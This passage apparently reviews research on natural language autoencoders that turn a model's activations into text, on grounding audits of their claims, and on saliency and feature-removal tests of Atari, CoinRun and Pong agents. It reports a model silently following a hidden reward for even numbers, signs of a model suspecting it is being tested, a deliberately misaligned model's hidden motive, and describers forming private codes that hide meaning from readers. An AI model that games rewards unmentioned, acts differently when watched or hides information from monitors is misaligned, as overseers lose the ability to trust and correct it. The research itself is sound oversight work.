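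The same post describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose training started from deliberately false summaries. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained in the usual way, although a judging model rated only 0.7% of its claims as accurate. The false summaries nearly always quoted the final word correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of what it needed.

The usual method also did poorly. Its claims fell from 21% accurate after training on the summaries to 7.6% at the end, while its FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70, so reconstruction can clearly improve while the claims become less accurate. The size of the drop may not carry over, because the experiment used a small model and only 20,000 documents, and both percentages are far below those for Opus 4.6.

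### Rewriting a claim and running the model

The reconstructor can also convert an edited description into a vector, which makes it possible to test how the edit affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

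The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. If R(z) is the reconstructor's output for a description z, the edit gives a direction:

Δ = R(edited z) − R(original z)

They added this direction to the activation h at the line break, after scaling it to a chosen fraction α of the activation's length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The researchers count about half of the attempts as successful. Some of the unsuccessful attempts produced odd text, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

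The scaling makes this less informative about the original description than it could be. Without scaling, the edited activation would be:

h + Δ = R(edited z) + [h − R(original z)]

The bracketed part is everything in the activation that the reconstructor failed to recover from the text. Adding the unscaled difference would therefore change the described content and keep the rest, as a necessity test on a claim should. But rescaling Δ to a fixed length means that an edit that barely changes the reconstruction shifts the activation as much as one that changes it a lot. The result shows that the direction can change the rhyme, but not how much the original "rabbit" content contributed to the rhyme.

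Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, scaled to the original length, but this had no effect on Opus 4.6. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly.

A poor reconstruction could explain why the model didn't write "mouse", but it doesn't easily explain why "rabbit" persisted after the researchers had overwritten the original vector. The model probably had access to the same plan elsewhere. If so, the description's claim about the rabbit was true, but the model didn't need the plan at that position. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently led to "mouse" at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

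In the rhyming experiment, the edited text contained the word that the model later wrote, so the vector might have promoted "mouse" in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. Opus nearly always answers with an even number and doesn't mention the reward. Without the line of code, it always gives an odd number.

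The researchers rewrote the description at the end of that line so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". They averaged the resulting directions over five descriptions of the same activation, added the average at that one token, and repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model gave more odd answers than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

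The random vector shows that an arbitrary disturbance is less effective than the edit, but not why the edit produces odd answers. The edit may have made the model treat even numbers as penalized, or it may only have weakened the information about the reward, in which case the model would return to the odd number that the user asked for. An experimenter could test this by having the user ask for an even number. The model would comply if the edit had only weakened the information about the reward, but might switch to odd numbers if the edit had made it represent a penalty.

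The behaviour is also fragile. Whether Opus answers with an even number depends on the size of the reward and on small numerical details of how the model runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Content that the text leaves out

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some of this variance reflects content missing from the description, and some may reflect content described in words that the reconstructor can't accurately convert into activations. The reconstructor can also fill gaps in the description using patterns learned in training, such as Korean names appearing in texts about the Joseon dynasty.

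The size of the unexplained part doesn't tell us how much it matters for behaviour. Suppose an agent's state consists of two independent parts, scenery with a variance of 9 and the position of a guard with a variance of 1. A text that conveys the scenery perfectly and omits the guard has an FVE of 0.9, but if the agent's action depends only on the guard, it leaves out everything relevant to the action. A text that conveys only the guard's position would include all of that information with an FVE of 0.1.

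Training favours the first kind of text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed the descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations over 500 training steps. Early in training, the descriptions became better at naming a plausible technique for a mathematics problem and at indicating when a book was written. Both abilities later declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that content that helps reconstruction little is replaced by content that helps it more.

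The MATS post gives a simple demonstration of this pressure, in which every summary used at the start of training included the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but dropped it within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. The sentence used up part of the 150-token limit on descriptions and, because it never varied, could not help distinguish one activation from another. Dropping it was an improvement, but the same pressure could remove a fact that accounts for little variance but determines what the model does.

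A verbalizer may also omit information because it isn't readily available in the activation it receives. Bazzani and Mossing tested models trained to keep a secret word. For six of these models, the standard verbalizer revealed the word more reliably from early layers than from the later layer it was trained on. Even a complete description of one activation can therefore leave out part of what the model is doing.

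A direct way to test for important omissions is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction from the unedited description and let the model continue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report replacements with edited reconstructions in their appendix, but they do not appear to report this simpler test. Researchers commonly use this test for sparse autoencoders. *SharedSAE* (2026) scores it with the same formula as causal scrubbing, except that a score of 0 corresponds to the model's error when the average activation replaces the real one, rather than its error on shuffled answers.

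For an NLA, a score near 1 would suggest that what the text omits matters little for those predictions. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the text might be incomplete, the reconstructor might have decoded it incorrectly, or the rebuilt vector might be unlike any the model normally produces.

The comparison with the average activation is essential. At the line break in the couplet, Opus 4.6 kept its rhyme even when the researchers replaced the whole activation with one describing a mouse, so an unedited reconstruction would probably have passed there too, however poor the description. If the average activation also leaves the rhyme unchanged, passing the test shows only that the rhyme doesn't depend on that activation. As in causal scrubbing, an average error can hide changes that cancel out. *SharedSAE* therefore also reports how far the model's probabilities for the next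 token have shifted, a measure that cannot be negative, so the shifts can't cancel out when averaged.

This test replaces the omitted content with the reconstructor's best guess. A closer match to the sufficiency test would redraw it from another real activation h₂ with description z₂:

h″ = R(z) + [h₂ − R(z₂)]

Each swap keeps the described content and replaces the unexplained part with one from elsewhere. If the model's predictions barely changed over many swaps, the description would be complete for those predictions. The combined vectors might still be off-distribution, so an experimenter would need to check how far they are from natural ones.

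### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can allow perfect reconstruction and still be wrong about what the internal state does. If "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" led the reconstructor to the same vector, the two descriptions would get the same score, although only the first helps to explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin.

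Šekrst and Geld point out that the deletion experiment doesn't address this problem, because all the deleted claims were about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept the same restriction. Nobody deleted a claim about what the model was planning or believed, and there would have been no independent record to check such a claim against.

Šekrst and Geld also argue, less convincingly, that the reconstructor responds to closeness instead of truth, because it penalizes related false claims less than unrelated ones. A claim that names the wrong Korean chronicle still correctly conveys that the text is about Korean history. The reconstructor may be using the true part of the claim, and the experiment can't rule this out.

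Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how finely a reconstructor distinguishes between descriptions by checking which of two descriptions led to a vector closer to the real activation. The verbalizer's own description led to the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the other description differed only in a single false claim, the verbalizer's own led to the closer vector just 60.2% of the time, about 1.5 standard errors above chance, in a sample of 35.

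This fits the view that the text identifies an activation without establishing whether each claim is true, but the evidence is limited. Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's description was true, and such descriptions contain many errors. If the original claim was false, there was no reason to expect it to produce a better reconstruction than the rewritten claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines individual claims in a much larger sample.

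Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the reward experiment as evidence that the description captured the model's "latent belief" about the situation before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edited words and the model reacts as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of output. The experiment can't show which, so the weaker reading is safer.

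The same question applies to descriptions of a model suspecting that it is being tested. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became less common, or at least no more common, when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more common when they pushed the model's internal state towards awareness of testing.

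Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. These experiments also test whether the description changes when the state does. They don't show whether the model would behave differently if the suspicion were removed.

The announcement describes turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, which suggests more than the technical paper claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer, being a complete language model, may infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that there is no way to tell which part of an activation led to which words. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, using them to generate hypotheses, and confirming these by other methods.

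The descriptions do seem useful as a source of hypotheses. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor without access to a deliberately misaligned model's training data found the model's hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% with other tools.

The descriptions have been less helpful for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of questions, each with one option marked. The marked option was correct for the first 30 questions and wrong for the last. A judge then used a description of the activation at the last mark to decide whether that mark had caused the model's error. Performance on this task stopped improving after 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method raised it substantially.

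They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. One explanation they offer is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better descriptions of the same activations wouldn't help much.

Šekrst and Geld propose adding a behavioural check to the method. An experimenter would edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim would count as unverified. If it does, the experimenter would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

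Anthropic's reading of the reward experiment points to a weakness in this check. If the added vector works by introducing the content of the new words, it might work just as well when the original claim was false. False claims about the input text would provide a control. For example, the description of the couplet quotes a line about "my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. An experimenter could change the jacket's colour in the description, steer the model with the resulting difference vector and count how often the new colour appears in its output. If edits to invented claims steer the model as well as edits to true ones, successful steering is not evidence that the original claim was true.

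## Flipping single claims in a released activation describer

Deleting a claim leaves a gap in a description, and the reconstructor was trained on descriptions without gaps. Replacing the claim with a false one avoids most of this problem. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a preprint from July 2026, Hiskias Dingeto of StackOne Technologies used this method to test 1,517 claims from a publicly released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B.

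### Changing one claim and nothing else

The audit begins by scoring the whole description z. As before, h is the real activation and R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor builds from the text. The score uses their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

score(z) = [cos(R(z), h) − floor] / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between mismatched reconstructions and activations, so a mismatched description scores about 0. For this NLA the floor was −0.001, so the score is practically equal to the cosine.

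Another language model then changes one claim to a false alternative, for example "a lawsuit in Ohio" to "a lawsuit in Texas":

grounding of claim c = score(z) − score(z with c changed)

A claim counts as grounded if the score falls by more than a chosen threshold. The term is a little misleading, because even a false claim is grounded if the reconstruction depends on it.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. Dingeto compared two editing models. The closed commercial one changed exactly one claim only 68.4% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The open model, Gemma-4-12B, made valid edits 99.3% of the time, so the audit used it and filtered out the invalid edits. To check for noise, Dingeto looked at edits that carried no grounding signal. In 95% of them, the score moved by 0.017 or less, which is below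 the lowest threshold.

The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but very few of their specific claims contributed measurably to that score.

| Fall in score required | Grounded claims (%) | 95% interval | After rejection sampling (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2 | 3.2–5.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 1.5–2.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.0–2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

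The last two columns show attempts to train the verbalizer to write more grounded text. Both raised the training score, which measured grounding clause by clause, but mostly because the verbalizer merged and repackaged its sentences. The separate audit of single claims showed no improvement.

### Why the test misses some claims

These percentages are a lower bound, because the score is not very sensitive. In one control, Dingeto added topics to descriptions and ranked them by the score to recover a topic that the activation was known to encode. This worked only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure at the middle threshold would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. It could be higher, since a specific claim is probably harder to detect than a topic.

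The geometry of the score explains some of this. Denamganaï measured how far small edits move the reconstruction in a released NLA for the same Qwen model, probably the same NLA. The original reconstruction was 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the error grew only to about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees.

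The same reasoning applies to the audit. Starting from a cosine of 0.84, an edit that moves the reconstruction at right angles to its error has to turn it by about 12.5 degrees to lower the score by 0.02, and by about 20 degrees to lower it by 0.05. The reconstructor could therefore respond clearly to a claim without the audit counting the claim as grounded. Measuring the angle between the reconstructions before and after the edit would detect such a response, but it wouldn't show that the claim improved the reconstruction.

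Many of the claims were probably false before editing, and there is no particular reason to expect a worse reconstruction when one wrong name replaces another. In a related experiment, Dingeto found that 74.7% of the claims in randomly sampled descriptions were false. If the same proportion holds for the 1,517 claims, about 380 were true. Even if all 32 claims grounded at the middle threshold were among these, about 8% of the true claims would be grounded, which is four times the headline figure but still low.

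As in the deletion test, repeated mentions of the same fact can also hide a claim's effect.

### The theme of the text carries most of the score

To find out what the reconstructor does use, Dingeto altered whole descriptions.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
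| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Rewording the text preserves most of the score, while removing the content words eliminates it, so the reconstructor must be using the text's meaning. But most single facts have little effect on the score. About 98% of the false claims lowered it by less than 0.05, whereas a paraphrase that kept the meaning lowered it by 0.09.

Denamganaï found the same imbalance. On average, edits that falsified one claim increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. One of the falsifying edits changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance.

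Dingeto concludes that the score tracks the gist of the input and not its specific facts. The masking result doesn't establish this by itself, because masking every content word removes the gist along with the facts and leaves a text unlike any the reconstructor trained on. A better test would change all the specific claims at once while keeping the theme, for example by turning a lawsuit over a patent in Ohio into one over a lease in Texas. If the score stayed near 0.84, the gist would be enough to produce it.

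Linear probes provide separate evidence that the activation itself contains few of the specifics. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, probes on single activations scored about 18% for the gist and about 6% for specific facts. Averaging the activations over many positions raised the gist score to about 50%.

A linear probe can miss information that the model itself can use, so Dingeto also applied Qwen's output layer to its hidden vectors. This test covered 316 false claims for which the correct answer was a single token. The correct token ranked in the top 50 for 0.6% of these claims at the layer the NLA describes, and for 10.1% at layer 27, near the end of the network. Some of the missing facts are easier to read in later layers, but neither method recovered most of them at any layer.

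Nobody appears to have replicated this audit. The closest independent evidence comes from Denamganaï, who found that original descriptions beat versions with one false claim 60.2% of the time. For six kinds of word swap that did not deliberately falsify anything, the rate was between 48% and 51%. So the reconstructor may be weakly sensitive to whether a claim is true, although the 60.2% comes from a small sample.

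### False words that carry true information

It is often hard to tell which facts an activation from ordinary text contains. Dingeto therefore trained small language models from scratch on 120,000 template stories. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, drawn at random from fixed lists. The NLA describes an activation taken after the name, place and object have appeared. The activity and ending come later, so the activation cannot contain them.

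The table shows how two NLAs described one story. One was trained on an ordinary model and the other on a model with RECAP, Dingeto's proposed remedy. The number next to each word shows how much the score fell when Dingeto changed that word.

| Fact | Correct answer | Ordinary model | Model trained with RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia (0.01) | Mia (0.33) |
| Place | forest | market (0.10) | forest (0.32) |
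| Object | compass | mirror (0.11) | compass (0.33) |
| Activity | juggle | paint (0.14) | juggle (0.00) |
| Ending | bead | shell (0.00) | acorn (0.00) |

The ordinary description scored 0.94 although four of its five claims are false. Its only true claim, the name, is ungrounded, while the false words "market", "mirror" and "paint" are grounded at the 0.05 threshold.

False words can help the reconstruction because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "market" when the character is in a forest. The reconstructor can learn to turn "market" into the vector for a forest, and the score will be high. Correcting the word to "forest" might lower the score. Dingeto calls this wording a private code. The term doesn't imply an intent to hide anything, since the networks' training doesn't require the words to have their ordinary meanings.

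Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, three on the stories and two on a second template about a marketplace. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80. Some codes used the slot for an event that had not happened yet, as "paint" does in the example, so a claim about the story's future carried information about something else.

An independent reconstructor can expose these codes. Dingeto trained one that had never seen the verbalizer's output, so it could not have learned that "market" stood for a forest. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop can't be explained by the second reconstructor simply being worse. The result was almost the same when the second reconstructor was trained on differently worded sentences.

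This control also distinguishes codes from false claims that help because they are partly true, like the one about the Korean chronicle. Partly true claims would also help an independent reconstructor.

It is less clear that released NLAs contain such codes. The Qwen descriptions kept 89% of their score after a paraphrase. Denamganaï likewise found that the median paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward the one produced from another conversation's description. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% of the way. However, one paraphrase in 20 moved it more than 25% of the way, even though a judging model considered the meaning unchanged. A template with five slots may encourage codes because the choice of word in each slot is the only way to pass on information, whereas free text offers many more ways.

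### Facts that are in the state but not in the text

In the marketplace stories, probes could decode some facts from the activation with 55% to 72% accuracy, but the verbalizer's descriptions were correct about them only 15% to 26% of the time. Dingeto calls this a readout gap, because the information is in the state but not in the text. In a storage gap, the information isn't in the state at all, so no verbalizer could recover it from that activation.

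The sufficiency test perturbs information that a vector contains but its description omits, which might affect behaviour. A complete description doesn't need to mention information absent from the vector, because that information cannot affect behaviour through the vector. The marketplace verbalizer fills every slot, so its readout gap appears as false statements. In free text, the same gap could appear as omissions, which nobody can detect by checking the claims one at a time.

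Bazzani and Mossing divide the readout gap further, into two cases. Training may not reward the verbalizer for reporting a fact because the fact contributes little to the reconstruction, or the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. More training can be expected to help only in the second case. They suggest that secret words and artificially injected concepts fall in the second case, because the verbalizer kept getting better at reporting both for most of its training.

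They also tried rewarding true claims directly. For the last 50 training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the text and several sampled continuations. Claims about the text became more accurate, although the same model judged both the reward and the final accuracy. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one rewarded throughout training mentioned only a "likely university setting".

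Choosing among finished descriptions reduces false claims only slightly. When Dingeto had a judging model pick the most truthful of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%.

### Training the model to keep facts readable

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. Two simpler approaches failed first. One trained the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, which had already lost information, so the model lost it too. The other relied on probes trained in advance, which stopped working within 1,500 further training steps because the model had changed how it encoded facts. The facts were still there, and a linear conversion fitted on about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations made the probes work again.

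RECAP stands for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". It attaches small linear classifiers, called heads, to one layer and trains them together with the model to predict chosen facts:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × head loss

The weight w controls how much the heads matter. The model cannot reduce the head loss by discarding the facts, because the correct answers come from the text. The heads and the model could still develop their own convention, so Dingeto measured readability with new probes trained afterwards.

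On the template stories, the new probes read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). New NLAs trained on these models almost always stated the chosen facts correctly, and no codes appeared.

The results on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, were more mixed. The chosen facts were which of 64 common content words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. Dingeto measured how often the probes ranked a word that was present above one that was absent, and this rose from 77–80% to 97–99%. The model's next-token loss increased by 0.010 nats, which is equivalent to giving the correct next token about 1% less probability and was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss increased by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or roughly 13% to 18% less probability.

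The descriptions improved much less than the probes. A new verbalizer's claims about which words were present were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% on the ordinary model. It also found only 29% of the words that were present, and a probe set to find the same share would have been right about 80% of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap. The probe is therefore a better source than the text for checking whether a particular word is in the state.

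Most of RECAP's benefit disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the heads, but applying the heads at every tenth step preserved most of it. RECAP did not make words outside the chosen list easier to read. In a test where an attacker edited the descriptions to hide false claims, the probes for chosen words remained much more reliable than the reconstruction score.

The heads need correct labels to train on, which are easy to get for words that have appeared in a text. An auditor would probably care more about a plan or a suspicion, for which nobody has reliable labels. RECAP also has to be part of the model's training, so it cannot help explain a model that someone else has already deployed.

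### What a grounded claim leaves open

The audit measures how much the reconstruction depends on a claim, so, like FVE, it can miss information that takes up little of the activation but determines what the agent does. If the guard's position accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length, reversing it in an otherwise perfect reconstruction lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.98. That drop of 0.02 is below the 0.05 threshold, so the audit labels the claim about the guard ungrounded, even if the agent's next action depends only on the guard's position.

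RECAP can produce the opposite error because it keeps chosen facts in the state whether or not the model uses them. When Dingeto altered the activation directly, the effect on the model's behaviour was only about 0.003. A claim about such a fact could be true, grounded and confirmed by an independent probe even if the model doesn't use the fact.

An experimenter could also use the 1,517 edited descriptions to run the behavioural check that Šekrst and Geld propose. For each claim, they would steer Qwen with the unscaled difference between the two reconstructions and measure how far its next-token probabilities shifted. Many shifts would probably be tiny, since most edits barely changed the score and Qwen might still get the original fact from other tokens. But a claim with a low grounding score and a large effect on the next token would be direct evidence that the reconstruction test had failed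 to detect something the model uses.

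## Changing what Atari and CoinRun agents are said to watch

An agent that plays a video game from the screen produces no text, so people write descriptions of what it is doing. Many of these descriptions rely on saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. One way to make a map is to blur a small region, run the agent's network again and record how much the output changes. Other methods cover a whole object with the background colour or calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

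Blurring a region is already a crude necessity test, with the usual risk that the blurred picture is off-distribution. The result shows only that some pixels matter, but people often draw much larger conclusions from it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as a claim that an agent in a submarine game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

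### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. They tested three such claims with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set variables such as the position of each brick. Toybox then draws the screen as usual, so the agent sees a normal image with no blurred patches.

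In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing a column of bricks opens a tunnel to the top rows, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim for it. Saliency maps seem to support this claim because they often highlight the tunnel. If the claim is right, the agent should respond similarly to a tunnel anywhere in the wall.

Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, expecting the saliency to move with the tunnel and keep roughly the same strength. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left and, in a separate test, mirrored the whole scene. The original pattern still didn't reappear, so the agent's response must depend on where the tunnel is.

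This experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. It shows that the saliency map was poor evidence for the claim, but the agent may still aim at tunnels. A direct test would move the tunnel and count how often the agent sends the ball through it.

### Changing the score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In the agent's saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. One possible explanation was that the agent had memorised a route and used the score to keep track of its place.

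Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, kept it constant, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and random numbers, which made the score jump around, as harmful to performance.

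The agent's play therefore depends on the displayed score, but this doesn't confirm that it uses the score to follow a route. A score that starts at 3,000 and falls never occurs in the real game, so the agent may have reacted badly only because the screen was unfamiliar. A more specific test would show the agent the score from a later point on its usual route and check whether it makes the move it normally makes at that score.

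The saliency of the score barely changed, even when the agent played much worse. For maps made by covering objects, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Only one was statistically significant according to the paper's text, but three were according to its table. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation, so the maps would have given a viewer little warning that the agent was playing worse.

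The third claim, that the agent avoids nearby enemies because it notices them, predicts that enemies become more salient as they approach. In ordinary play, the maps made by blurring showed this pattern for all five enemies, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, only one enemy still showed a significant correlation in that direction, at −0.13. The samples for the other four were smaller, but correlations as strong as those in ordinary play would probably have been significant for some of them. Something else that tends to accompany a nearby enemy, perhaps the part of the board where the agent and enemy meet, may have caused the original pattern.

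As in Breakout, the outcome measured was saliency. To judge the claim about avoidance, we would need to know whether the agent turns away from an enemy placed next to it.

### Removing labelled features from a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested their labels in *Understanding RL Vision* by measuring what the agent did. They used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin at the end of a level. The game generates a new layout for each level. Their agent saw one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones.

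The researchers looked for directions in one of the network's layers that strongly influenced its estimate of success. They labelled each direction based on the parts of the screen that activated it most, using labels such as "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" and "enemy moving left". To remove a feature, they changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the feature's direction. This has the same effect as projecting the direction out of the activations at every position in the image, as INLP does with word vectors.

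The outcome here is how often the agent dies and what kills it. Each row of the table covers 10,000 levels and gives the percentage that the agent failed for each reason.

| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
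| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common without increasing any other kind of failure. This is good evidence that the agent uses the feature to avoid buzzsaws, because general damage to the network would probably have increased collisions with enemies too.

The other edit was less specific. It made collisions with left-moving enemies about 29 times as common, but collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 levels to 97. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities and note that enemies can change direction. The agent may have failed to notice some enemies while they were moving left, then collided with them after they turned around. That could explain the increase, but they don't report testing it. Counting only collisions with enemies that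 had never moved left while on the screen would be one way to check.

The last row of the table provides a comparison that most necessity tests lack. Making the buzzsaws invisible removes all visual information about them, so it shows how much the agent depends on seeing them by any means. Removing the labelled feature caused 39% of that increase in deaths:

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 0.39

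Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The agent must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so removing the feature alone understates how much the agent relies on information about them.

The labels also leave out some of what activates the features. At one point, the agent's own crouching figure activated the buzzsaw feature, and the agent's estimated chance of success fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The coin feature also responds to a white square in the corner of the screen showing that the agent is running right at full speed, so removing this feature might also remove some information about speed.

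Labels like these may be available only for agents with varied training. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels, the agents completed 62% to 64% of new levels, and two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of their features interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the agents completed 99% of new levels, and the researchers judged 70% to 96% of the features interpretable. These judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

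Even training data with many levels can make two descriptions impossible to distinguish. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far end of the level, so an agent that pursues the coin and one that just runs right behave the same way. Koch, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and found that their agents still headed for the end of the level. An agent can therefore have a feature that detects coins even if it isn't running towards the coin.

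### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose actions with a readable decision tree, using the positions of objects and the distances between them. The tree for Pong compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. An agent that plays well seems to follow the ball, so describing it that way can leave out an important cause of its actions.

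This strategy works because the game makes its built-in opponent follow the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue.

The researchers then hid the opponent but let it keep playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks trained on the screen image. Saliency maps of the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not show that the agents depended so heavily on the opponent.

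Hiding the opponent tests whether "it follows the ball" is a sufficient description of the agent, because the ball stays visible and the only change is to something the description omits. The description fails this test, but a screen without an opponent is also outside the training distribution. Freezing the opponent after it returns the ball is a better test, because all three objects stay visible in ordinary positions.

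In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain how they made this version of Pong. They couldn't edit the original game's code, so they changed values in its memory while it was running. The game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places. Changing one moves the paddle, but changing the other has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. An experimenter who changed only the overwritten value might have concluded that the game didn't use the stored height.

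Agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, averaged 16.0 points in ordinary Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. With the frozen opponent, they averaged −12.6. Agents trained against the frozen opponent from the start averaged 18.1, and human players did about equally well in both versions, so the drop wasn't because the game had become harder.

The original agents still kept about a fifth of their lead over random play, which averaged −20.1. So "it follows the opponent" is probably not a complete description either. The agents may have used the ball to some extent, or benefited from the opponent freezing where it hit the ball, which hints at the ball's path.

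Resampling states from ordinary games would probably not have revealed the problem, because the opponent's paddle is almost always close to the ball's height. Similarly, the guard was almost always absent when the toy agent had the key.

The original agents needed the opponent's position, but agents can also learn to play Pong well without it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs of their readable agents before training, the agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for those that could see it. The agents trained without the opponent could also play when it was hidden.

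### Tests on more agents and games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the frozen-opponent test with agents trained by six algorithms. These agents had trained for 200 million frames, 20 times as many as the PPO agents in the earlier experiment.

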